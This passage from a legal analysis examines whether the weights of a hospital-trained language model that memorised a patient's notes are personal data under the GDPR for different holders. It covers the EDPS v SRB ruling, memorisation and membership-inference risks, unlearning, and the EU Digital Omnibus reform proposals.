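Brännvall and colleagues work out when this reasoning holds. Training cannot add information about Mia that was not in the records. If the people inside the environment could not identify her from those records, someone who receives the model cannot either, unless that person has information or means that the people inside lacked. They present this as a technical argument and leave open whether it would be enough in law.

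Few recipients will meet this condition. A recipient with less information overall can still fail it by having information that the people inside the environment lack. The clinic, for example, has far less computing power than the environment, but it knows when Mia saw her doctor. The condition also has to hold for as long as the recipient keeps the model. It has to cover effort too, because a finished model can make it easy to draw an inference that would have taken a lot of work inside the environment. If training started from an existing model, that model's weights must have been anonymous for the people inside as well.

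The company itself can fail the condition, because it has more means of identifying patients once it leaves the environment. Inside, it had only the coded records, but at its own office it can combine the weights with its customer data, the internet and whatever its employees know.

For publicly posted weights, the argument works only if the training records were anonymous for everyone. In that case, the hospital could have published the records too. A model trained on records that were anonymous only for the company needs its own assessment before anyone posts it online.

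### The same file in different hands

The table assumes that the model has retained the passage about Mia and that nobody has the means to get information beyond what the table lists.

| Holder | Access | Information about patients | Effort needed to identify Mia | Legal limits | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Weights | Full records | Very low | None on identifying its own patients | Weights are personal data |
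| Contractor acting for the hospital | Weights | None of its own | Very high without the hospital | Hospital's instructions and processor duties | Weights are personal data because the hospital's perspective applies |
| Independent company that keeps the file | Weights | None | Very high | Perhaps a licence term | Weights may be anonymous |
| Independent company that sells the file to other hospitals | Weights | None, but its customers have patient records | Low for some customers | Perhaps a licence term | Weights are personal data for the sale and indirectly for the company |
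| Clinic | Answers | Records of some of the same patients | One query | Medical confidentiality and terms of service | Answers about Mia are personal data, but the clinic has no weights |
| Stranger who downloads the file | Weights | None | Very high | Perhaps a licence term | Weights may be anonymous |
| Former husband who downloads the file | Weights | Appointment letters | Very low | Perhaps a licence term | Mia is identifiable, though the GDPR may not cover private use |

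On the absolute approach, the weights would be personal data for every holder, because the hospital can identify Mia. After *EDPS v SRB*, the hospital's ability to identify her is no longer enough to make them personal data for everyone. The company and the hospital can have identical copies of the file, yet it may be that only the hospital has duties under the GDPR. The legal scholar Arga e Lima, whom Brännvall and colleagues cite, takes a similar view of AI models in general. He accepts that they memorise personal data, but considers them anonymous for parties without reasonable means of extracting it.

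The legal status of the weights can change for a holder even if the weights stay the same. If the independent company bought the clinic, it would gain access to records of some of the same patients, and weights that had been anonymous for the company could become personal data.

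## Where does the analogy with IP addresses and coded comments fail?

The holder-by-holder results for Mia Müller rest on an analogy with *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB*. In both cases, one party had information about a person and another had the name, and the dispute was about whether the two could realistically be combined. Applying the same reasoning to a weights file assumes that the file is information about patients and lacks only their identities. But weights differ from a server log or a set of comments in at least six ways, some of which matter much more than others.

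### Is there a record at all?

In both cases, the disputed information was in distinct records whose existence nobody doubted. Breyer concerned a log with a line for each request to a website, and EDPS v SRB concerned written comments, each with a code attached.

Nobody can point to a record of Mia in the weights. The EDPB accepts in its 2024 opinion that AI models usually contain no records that someone could isolate or link, only parameters that represent probabilities. If the weights contain no record of Mia, there is nothing to attach a name to, so it makes no sense to ask who could supply one.

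The best reply is that how information is encoded makes no legal difference. In *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU described the data in its earlier cases about IP addresses and consent strings as "inherently impersonal", but still considered them connected to identifiable people. Information can also relate to a person who has no separate entry in the data. The EDPB's draft guidelines give the example of a company that asks team members to rate, from 1 to 5, how far its culture encourages them to learn from mistakes. Each manager sees only how many people chose each score. If the whole team took part and nobody chose more than 3, the manager knows that every member is critical of the culture, even though the table has no row for any of them.

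The lack of a visible record therefore doesn't prove that the weights contain nothing about Mia. But the reply about encoding works only if the file encodes something about her, which the other side denies. Anyone can check what a digital photo encodes by opening the file, because any standard program will show the same picture. No program turns a weights file into a list of what it has retained. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word, which is far too wide a range to support a conclusion about one patient.

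This also changes the order in which the legal questions can be answered. In *Breyer*, the German judges could accept that the log contained information about Mr Breyer before anyone considered what the website could do to identify him. In *EDPS v SRB*, the comments related to their authors because they were the authors' opinions. With weights, someone has to try techniques on the file to find out whether it relates to Mia, and the EDPB accepts that aggregate data may relate to a person if a technique could reveal information about that person. The available means therefore matter for the "relating to" condition as well as for identifiability, which neither ruling had to consider.

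One could still treat the two conditions separately. Brännvall and colleagues use "leakage" for the extent to which a model depends on one person's data, and treat it as a property of the model whether or not anyone exploits it. On that basis, comparing models trained with and without Mia's data would show whether the weights relate to her, and the means available to each holder would matter only to whether that holder could identify her. This approach would be tidier than the one in the guidelines, but the CJEU has not endorsed it.

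### A key or a technique?

Breyer's internet provider had a register of its customers, and the SRB had a database that matched codes to investors. In each case, one party held the information and could refuse to share it, so it made sense to ask who else could get it. The definition of pseudonymised data depends on the same arrangement, because someone has to keep the additional information separately.

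Extracting Mia's passage from the weights depends partly on a technique, such as entering thousands of prompts or running a published attack. The hospital can't keep a publicly known technique secret the way it can a list of names, so the company can try it without the hospital's cooperation.

Encrypted data is a closer comparison. Suppose the hospital encrypts its patient records and gives the company the file without the key. The company could try to get the key or break the encryption. The EDPB's guidelines cover both. They count decryption methods that another party controls among the means of identifying someone indirectly. They also require an assessment of whether a holder without the key could realistically decrypt the data, for example by exploiting a weakness in the encryption. A technique can therefore be a means of identification, just as access to a register can. The factors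 in recital 26, which include cost, time and available technology, are well suited to assessing a technique.

By contrast, people can say in advance how strong good encryption is. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a trillion every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. Unless someone finds a flaw in the encryption method or in how the hospital used it, this effort is plainly disproportionate.

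The comparable figure for Mia was 6.4 billion combinations of birth date, visit date and doctor. At 1,000 combinations a second, the company could try them all in 74 days. It would then have to recognise the real passage among billions of answers, which may be the harder part. But the 6.4 billion figure is unreliable because it depends on the passage appearing only when someone enters all three details, and a prompt that nobody has thought of might produce it at the first attempt.

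Ordinary training isn't designed to hide data, as encryption is. This weakens the analogy with *EDPS v SRB*, where the CJEU accepted that coded comments might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if the protective measures were actually in place and worked. The hospital removed names from the notes before training, but that does not stop the model from reproducing the rest of a passage. Differential privacy is closer to encryption, because the developer chooses its strength in advance.

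Part of what the company lacks is information, namely Mia's appointment details. These work somewhat like a key, but Mia, her former husband, the clinic and the hospital all have copies, so the hospital could not keep them separate.

None of this prevents a court from applying the relative test, but it can change the result. Suppose a model outputs a patient's full name and diagnosis when given an empty prompt. Anyone with the file and an ordinary computer can then identify that patient, so the relative and absolute approaches give nearly the same answer. The answer differs between holders only to the extent that extraction depends on facts some of them know and others don't. Extraction in Mia's case depends on such facts, so the comparison with coded comments works fairly well for her.

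### What does the attacker learn from a membership test?

The website and Deloitte had information but lacked a name. In a membership test, the attacker often has the name already, because the test requires the person's record. Someone who tests Mia's full hospital record already knows who she is and what illness she has, and can learn only whether the record was in the training data.

Confirming that a patient's record was in the training data tells an attacker almost nothing new if the hospital trained the model on all its patients. It reveals more if the training data covers only people with one illness, like that of the immunotherapy model described earlier, and the attacker's record doesn't mention that illness. An insurer with only Mia's routine blood results could then learn her diagnosis by confirming that those results were in the training data.

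Knowing that someone is in a model's training data can also help reveal their diagnosis from another source. The EDPB describes a chart that counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and abbreviated postcode. To infer a person's diagnosis from it, one must know these three details and that the person is in the data. Suppose the chart shows four women with Mia's year of birth and abbreviated postcode, all with HIV. A membership test on a model trained on the same patients could reveal that she is one of the four and therefore has HIV.

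The attacker might not need the exact record, since Knolle and colleagues found that patients' old ECGs could affect predictions about ECGs taken from them much later. But they needed many models to detect this effect, so it is only weak evidence that a similar record could be enough.

Even a fact as minor as "this record was in the training data" can be personal data, because the definition covers "any information". The log in *Breyer* showed only that Mr Breyer had visited certain public websites on certain dates, and the EDPB gives the example of someone inferring from a dataset that a person called Alex belongs to a rowing club. Under the draft guidelines, however, an inference counts against the anonymity of the data only if it could affect the person's rights or interests, and membership of a general hospital's dataset may not meet that condition.

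What a membership test reveals also depends on who runs it. The hospital already knows whose records it used, and most strangers don't have a record to test. The test could inform those who have all or part of Mia's record but don't know where else it went, such as an insurer or another clinic. The relative test is good at identifying such holders. A successful membership attack in a laboratory therefore doesn't by itself show that a medical model is personal data for a particular company. That also depends on whether the company could get the records and what membership would reveal to it.

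### How sure must the holder be?

Entering a code from the comments into the SRB's database gives one investor's name, but asking a language model about a patient may give either the true diagnosis or an equally plausible invented one. If the company can't tell which it has, it has arguably learned nothing about Mia.

In the earlier cases, the link to a person was not entirely certain. A whole household can share an IP address, and according to the CJEU, Deloitte received only one copy of any duplicated comment and didn't know whether one investor or several had submitted it. But the information itself was not in doubt, since someone at that address had requested the page and someone had written the comment. If a user enters Mia's name and date of birth into a medical model, the answer is clearly about her, but it may not be true. The Court's standard of an insignificant risk of identification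 addresses uncertainty about who the person is, and neither ruling dealt with uncertainty about whether the information is true.

False information can be personal data too, but that is little help in classifying the weights. A stronger reply is that the holder doesn't need certainty. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the results need only be reliable enough to treat someone differently. Attackers can also improve their chances of finding memorised text. KC and colleagues describe how researchers extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early language model, by generating text in bulk and selecting the passages it had probably memorised. Some of these contained names and contact details.

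To see how much selection can help, suppose the company asks the model about 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have HIV. The model attributes HIV to 25 people and is right about 5 of them, so 20% of its attributions are correct. The company then keeps only the attributions to which the model gave an unusually high probability. If this leaves 4 of the 5 true attributions and 1 of the 20 false ones, 80% of those remaining are correct. Such selection is easier with the weights than through a query service. Brännvall and colleagues note that an attacker using a query service may have to estimate these probabilities from the model's answers.

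Whether 20% is enough depends on what the holder might do with it. A doctor would not start treatment on that basis, but an insurer might well ask for a blood test. The guidelines don't give a figure, so experts and courts will have to argue about it, which they can do within the relative test because it already concerns likelihoods. If the company cannot tell the true answers from the false ones, as in the EDPB's example of the single correctly inferred salary, it has no effective means of identification.

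### One file for 20,000 patients

A website can delete one line of its log, and the SRB could have withheld a comment that identified its author, without changing whether the other entries were personal data. The hospital can't remove Mia's data from the weights in this way, and under the EDPB's rule one exposed patient is enough to bring the whole file under the GDPR.

Suppose each of the 20,000 patients has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed, independently of the others. On average, two of them will be. With a table of records, the hospital could find and delete two rows and share the remaining 19,998. With a weights file, the chance that at least one patient is exposed, and the entire file therefore affected, is

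1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

With 1,000 patients and the same individual risk, it would be about 10%. Training on more patients usually lowers each patient's risk, but if the drop is too small, the file as a whole becomes more likely to be personal data.

One could reply that the comments were not perfectly separable by investor either. If three investors had submitted the same text and Deloitte had received only one copy, deleting it for one investor would have deleted it for all three. But the SRB could still identify the text in question.

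A technical reply is that developers can remove a patient's influence from a trained model, a process called unlearning. Brännvall and colleagues explain that exact unlearning means retraining at least part of the model, which is expensive if the model is large. Approximate methods can avoid this, but someone then has to test whether the patient's influence is gone, and such a test can miss things, as can the tests developers run before release. Unlearning also changes only the hospital's copy of the weights, not the copies it has already given away.

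The EDPB supports its rule by comparing it with *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, which concerned sensitive and ordinary data that nobody could separate. The comparison is not very close, because all the data in that case was personal and the Court had to decide whether the stricter rules for sensitive data applied to the whole set. With weights, the question is whether the GDPR applies at all. Even so, the rule is hard to avoid, since the company can't copy or run the part of the file that concerns nobody without also copying or running the part that concerns Mia.

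It is less clear whether the file is also personal data about the other patients. It would be strange if all 20,000 could demand access to their data because the model had memorised one patient's notes. The guidelines refer to treating such a dataset as "containing" personal data, which suggests that only Mia could rely on the GDPR. Different holders may also be able to identify different people. The former husband recognises Mia, while the clinic might recognise several dozen patients it has treated, so the file could be personal data for both, but about different patients.

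The two rulings offer no guidance on how to classify a single object, such as a model's weights, that might identify some people and not others. The Court never had to decide this, because each log entry in *Breyer* came from one connection and each comment in *EDPS v SRB* had at least one author.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A weights file on the public internet remains available for as long as anyone keeps a copy, and attacks improve in the meantime. In the two cases before the Court, someone could have reacted if the data had turned out to be riskier than expected. The SRB gave a limited number of Deloitte's staff access to the comments on a dedicated server, and the German websites held their own logs and could delete them. In the SRB case, the Court could also assess identifiability at a definite moment, because the duty to inform investors depended on the SRB's position when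 it collected their comments.

Brännvall and colleagues imagine a company that posts its weights online after testing them against known attacks. A few years later, someone publishes a stronger attack, and the company can't withdraw the file. As an example of how quickly this can happen, they note that language models have made it feasible to link free-text records to other data on a large scale. Sharing the weights only with a known partner doesn't fully solve the problem, because the partner may later obtain new information about patients, for instance after a data breach. Shutting down a query service may not be enough either, because an attacker may have saved the old answers and can reanalyse them with a better method.

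The best reply is that the relative test already covers future developments. Recital 26 refers to both the technology available at the time and technological developments. In *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU required that Deloitte be unable to undo the protection "during any processing" under its control, so the condition applies throughout the processing and not just at one moment. The EDPB wants holders to consider reasonably foreseeable developments and treats data as personal again once the risk of identification is no longer insignificant.

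Like weights, other data can be impossible to recall once released. In the same scenario, Brännvall and colleagues include a public agency that posts a table of records under an open licence, and nobody can recall it. Someone could also download an encrypted file today and keep it until a way to break the encryption appears. The contrast is therefore more between a controlled transfer and a public release than between comments and weights.

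This reply works well for attacks that experts can foresee. A developer can allow for them by testing against a stronger attacker than it expects. But according to Brännvall and colleagues, this margin covers attackers with more information or resources and may not cover a better attack. A differential privacy guarantee doesn't depend on predicting attacks, but most developers don't have one.

Small risks also accumulate. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone finds an attack that exposes Mia. Over 40 years, the chance that this happens at least once is

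1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%

A court might consider a 2% risk insignificant but would hardly say the same of 55%, and neither ruling settles which period counts. For onward transfers, the CJEU referred to third parties that "have" means of identifying someone, which suggests that methods not yet invented do not count. The reference to technological developments suggests that they do, but it is hard to say how far ahead a hospital must look when a child whose records it uses in 2026 could still be alive in 2100.

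It is also unclear who should act when the weights become personal data again. The EDPB would hold the controller accountable for any processing from then on. The hospital can delete its own copy, but a student who downloaded the file may never hear about the new attack. Under the guidelines, an organisation that suffers a security incident that makes people identifiable should check whether it has to report a breach. But if researchers publish a new attack, no organisation has suffered an incident, so it isn't obvious who should check.

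### Which differences can the relative test absorb?

Suppose an expert could tell a court exactly what each holder can extract from the weights today, at what cost and how reliably. The court would then know whether the technique is cheap or prohibitively expensive for the company, what an insurer could learn from a membership test and how often the model's answers about Mia are true. It would still have to decide how much risk is too much, as courts must for IP addresses. The use of a technique instead of a key, the attacker's need for a record and the uncertainty of the answers therefore make the relative test harder to apply, because the evidence is difficult to get, but the question is the same as in *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB*.

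The expert could not resolve the other differences. Even if everyone agreed that the model reproduces Mia's diagnosis, lawyers who share Hamburg's original view would still say that only the answer is information about her. If the court knew that she was the only exposed patient, it would still have to decide whether her data can determine the status of an inseparable file in relation to the other 19,999. Even with a complete list of today's attacks, it would have to decide whether to judge a permanent release by those attacks alone or also by later ones. The relative test determines whose means of identification count, but it does not settle any of these three issues.

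Of these open questions, the one about the missing record has the best answer so far. If the model produces a passage only because Mia's notes were in its training data, it is hard to explain the passage unless the weights have retained it. There is little on inseparable files and permanent releases beyond the EDPB's draft guidelines, which do not bind the CJEU.

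## What follows from each answer, and would the proposed GDPR reform settle it?

If the weights are personal data, the hospital processes health data whenever it stores, copies, runs or shares the file. If they are anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to any of this. The answer can also differ between the hospital and the company, as it may for the model that has retained Mia Müller's notes.

### If the weights are personal data

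The hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. A private company can often rely on legitimate interests, which means that it has a good reason to process the data and the patients' interests don't outweigh that reason. A public hospital can't use this basis for its official tasks, and would usually rely on the basis for public-interest tasks assigned by law.

Because the file retains health data, the hospital and the company each also need an exemption under Article 9(2). The most relevant exemptions cover explicit consent, health care and scientific research. The health care exemption may cover a hospital that uses the model to write reports on its own patients, but probably not a company that sells the model as software. The research exemption needs a basis in EU or national law. The hospital might therefore have a legal ground for keeping the file but not for sharing it.

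If the company is outside the European Economic Area, the hospital must also follow the rules on transfers. It can send the weights to a country whose data protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate. Otherwise it usually needs safeguards such as standard contract terms, but someone who posts the file online has nobody to sign them with.

Mia could ask the hospital for a copy of her data. Sending her the weights would tell her nothing and might expose other patients. It would make more sense for the hospital to prompt the model with her details and send her whatever it produces from her notes, although this would show only what those prompts bring out.

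A request to the company is more complicated. The weights may be anonymous for the company because it doesn't know Mia's date of birth, last visit or doctor. If she includes these details in her request, the company can identify her passage. The weights then arguably become personal data for the company, at least in relation to her. Under Article 11, a controller that can't identify people must answer their requests if they supply information that lets it do so. But this rule covers only those who already process personal data, so the company might refuse to look.

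Mia can also ask for erasure, for instance if she has withdrawn her consent and the hospital has no other legal ground. The right has exceptions, including one for research that erasure would seriously impair. The EDPB suggests that developers who rely on legitimate interests could accept erasure requests even when the law doesn't require it. It also suggests that they could let people report memorised data and how to reproduce it, so that the developer can try to remove the data.

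Under Article 19, a hospital that erases Mia's data must normally tell everyone it disclosed that data to. But if the weights are anonymous for the company, the GDPR does not require the company to delete anything when it gets the notice. The hospital can address this in advance with a contract that requires the company to replace the file on request.

### Why erasure is hard

To remove Mia from the weights with certainty, the hospital has to retrain the model without her records. If 200 of the 20,000 patients asked for erasure in a year, the hospital could collect the requests and retrain 12 times, because the GDPR normally gives it a month to respond. Monthly retraining would be impractical for a large language model.

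The hospital could reduce the work by dividing the patients into 20 groups of 1,000, training a separate model on each group and combining the answers. One request would then affect only one model. But with about 17 requests a month, spread randomly over the groups, the expected share of models to retrain is

1 − (19/20)^17 ≈ 58%

The hospital would still have to retrain about 12 of the 20 models every month. Each model would also train on data from fewer patients, which may make it less accurate and more likely to memorise individual records.

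Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead of fully retraining the model. The length-of-stay model shows why the result is only approximate. The 80-year-old's record raised w from 0.05 to 0.0532. Suppose the next patient was 50 and stayed 4 days, and b stays at 1. Training on that second record raises w to 0.05337. To remove the 80-year-old, the hospital might subtract the 0.0032 that the first record added, which gives 0.05017. Training without the 80-year-old would have given 0.05025. The two values differ because the first record also affected how much the second one changed w. Here the error is tiny and easy to calculate, but in a large model such effects build up over many thousands of steps, and nobody can work them out exactly without retraining.

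Both methods are hard to verify. Because training involves chance, a retrained file will differ from the old one in nearly every weight, whether or not the hospital left Mia out. An authority would have to trust the hospital's logs or repeat the training under exactly the same conditions.

To check whether approximate unlearning worked, the hospital could compare the model with one retrained without Mia's record, but it chose unlearning to avoid the expense of retraining. It could instead enter the prompts that used to produce her passage, but even if the passage no longer appears, a differently worded prompt may still produce it, as happened when Nolte and colleagues edited GPT-J. Attack tests don't help much because they reveal little about a single person, as Brännvall and colleagues warn, and nobody can run one for Mia after deleting her record.

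### If the weights are anonymous

If the weights contain no personal data, the hospital doesn't need a legal basis under the GDPR to share the file or post it online, and nobody can use the GDPR to demand access to it or erasure from it. Mia loses these rights over the file, but she also needs them less, provided the assessment was correct.

The training still involved personal data, so the hospital needed a legal basis and an Article 9 exemption to use the patient records. It also had to tell patients what it was doing and keep the records secure. Those duties continue for any records it still has. Making the model anonymous is also a use of personal data, and authorities can examine that step.

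The GDPR also applies when people use the model. A doctor at the clinic who enters a patient's age and symptoms is processing that patient's health data, and the model's answer about an identifiable patient is also personal data. If the company runs the query service, it receives the doctor's prompts and needs to determine whether it handles them for the clinic or for its own purposes. Reusing the prompts to improve the model would need a separate justification.

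### If the training was unlawful

According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion, if the hospital trained the model without a valid legal basis, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the authority may order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, and the authority can consider whether retraining would be enough.

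The opinion then describes three scenarios:

- **The same controller uses a model that retains personal data.** Authorities decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful. If the hospital relies on legitimate interests, it must take into account that the training was unlawful and that patients may not expect the later use.
- **Another controller uses a model that retains personal data.** The company must check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. Relevant questions include where the data came from, whether someone obtained it through a data breach and whether an authority or court has already found a violation. The greater the risk to patients, the more thorough the check should be.
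- **The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** The GDPR doesn't apply to the operation of the model, so the unlawful training shouldn't affect it. The developer has to demonstrate that the model is anonymous, and authorities can still act against the training.

The third scenario gives developers a strong incentive to make their models anonymous. It also means a developer could break the law during training and still end up with a model that others may use freely. The EDPB limits this advantage by preserving the authorities' powers over the training, including the power to order a model's deletion, but it doesn't explain when deleting an anonymous model would be proportionate. It also notes that national law can be stricter. In Italy, for example, nobody may use data processed in violation of data protection rules.

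The EDPB wrote these scenarios before *EDPS v SRB* and didn't consider a model that is personal data for one controller and anonymous for another. If the hospital trained such a model unlawfully, the hospital's use would fall under the first scenario. The company could argue for the same result as in the third scenario, even though nobody had anonymised the model for the hospital. Authorities would have to decide whether the company could skip the checks in the second scenario.

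### The Commission's proposal

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes three sentences the Commission wanted to add to the definition of personal data. Under the first, information would be "not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity" just because someone else can identify the person. Under the second, it would not be personal for an entity that can't identify the person by means the entity is reasonably likely to use. Under the third, it would not become personal for that entity "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" has such means.

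In a joint opinion on 10 February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS argued that the proposal would narrow the definition of personal data beyond what the CJEU had decided in *EDPS v SRB*, and that it overlooked earlier rulings that took a broad view of identifiability. They objected especially to the sentence about later recipients, citing what the CJEU had held about passing data on. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that they also thought a definition should state what personal data is, not what it isn't. They opposed letting the Commission use implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation, to decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal, because that would affect the scope of the law.

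The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, which wrote the *National Law Review* article, replied that the proposal reflects the Court's long-standing approach. It accepted that the sentence about later recipients could cause uncertainty, but considered this a problem of wording, not substance. The firm is largely right about the other two sentences, which stay close to the ruling on pseudonymised data. But the sentence about later recipients is a matter of substance, because it could determine whether the company may sell or publish the weights without complying with the GDPR.

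### The Council's and Parliament's positions

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the new definition from its first draft in February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this and the removal of the Commission's power to adopt rules on pseudonymisation. The blog Truth on the Market had supported putting the relative approach in the definition. In June, its *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the definition's removal and objected that much of the reform had moved to recitals and EDPB guidance, leaving the EDPB with more power.

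The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The definition of personal data stays the same, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that part of the Commission's idea has returned in a new Article 25a. Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that can't identify the person. If the third party passed the data to someone who can, that would again count as processing personal data. Processors would always be subject to the GDPR. The EDPB would explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

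The Council also kept the Commission's plan, now in Article 88bis, to let developers rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop or operate AI. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, and the organisation argues that the safeguards the Council added would apply anyway. KIberblick is less critical, because developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. For patient records, the change would matter less than either account suggests, since legitimate interests don't replace the exemption that Article 9 requires for health data.

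Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. That position is not law, and the Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament.

Parliament had not adopted a position by early December. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting Parliament's position, thinks the reform should not change the definition of personal data. But GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members, so her view may not prevail. Rudl expected a position in February 2027, but that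 date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its negotiations after a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

### Leftover health data in AI models

The Commission also proposed a new exemption from Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in AI training even though the developer tried to avoid it. A developer who finds such data in the training datasets or the model would have to remove it. If removing it took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

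This rule assumes that a model can contain personal data, since otherwise a developer could never find any there. That is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's original argument that storing a language model never involves processing personal data. But a rule about what to do if a model contains sensitive data doesn't show whether a particular model does, or how to find out.

The Council kept a version of this exemption. According to KIberblick, it allows sensitive data in training data only incidentally and as a remnant. The developer must delete any it finds or, if this is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. The duty to control outputs suggests that the data can survive in the model, though someone who shares Hamburg's view could reply that personal data first appears in the output. If KIberblick's account of the threshold is exact, the Council's version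 is stricter than the Commission's, because retraining a model without certain records is usually possible, even if expensive, and a developer could not choose a filter just to save money.

Neither version would help the hospital much, because it deliberately trained its model on patient records. The exemption better suits a company that collects text from the web and finds that some of it describes people's illnesses. If that company can't remove the data from its model, it would have to keep the data from third parties. That would make it difficult to release the weights, because anyone who received them could bypass the company's filters. The company could more easily offer a query service.

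### What would change for the weights?

The table covers the case where the weights relate to Mia, because they retain the passage from her notes, but the company can't identify her.

| Situation | Position after *EDPS v SRB* | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital keeps the weights | Personal data | Personal data | Personal data |
| Contractor runs the model for the hospital | Personal data according to the EDPB, but the CJEU left this open | Perhaps not personal data for the contractor | GDPR applies to the contractor |
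| Independent company keeps the file | May be anonymous | Not personal data for the company | Not personal data for the company if the weights count as pseudonymised |
| Company sells the file to a hospital that can identify Mia | Personal data for the sale and indirectly for the company | Not personal data for the company merely because of the buyer's means | Sale counts as processing personal data if the weights count as pseudonymised |

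The Commission's proposal would change the most for a company that passes the weights on. The company could post them online and argue that they were not personal data for it, even though Mia's former husband could download the file and find her diagnosis. The hospital would still be responsible for giving the company the file, but might have no control over the posting.

The Council's text would change less and would settle the position of contractors. But Article 25a may not cover weights. It applies to pseudonymised data, which requires the details that link the data to a person to be kept separately, and nobody does this with the details that make the model produce Mia's passage. If Article 25a doesn't apply, the existing definition of personal data does, and the company would still have to rely on the case law.

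Both texts deal mainly with who can identify a person. The Commission's sentences cover information that already relates to someone, and the Council's article covers pseudonymised data. Neither contains a method for deciding whether a particular weights file relates to Mia, or how much leakage is too much.

The EDPB might address these points in the guidance that the Council wants, but that could take a while. Under a draft from May, described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the EDPB's chair would have up to 12 months after the reform enters into force to request an opinion on pseudonymisation. Under its current rules, the EDPB could then take up to 14 weeks to adopt the opinion.
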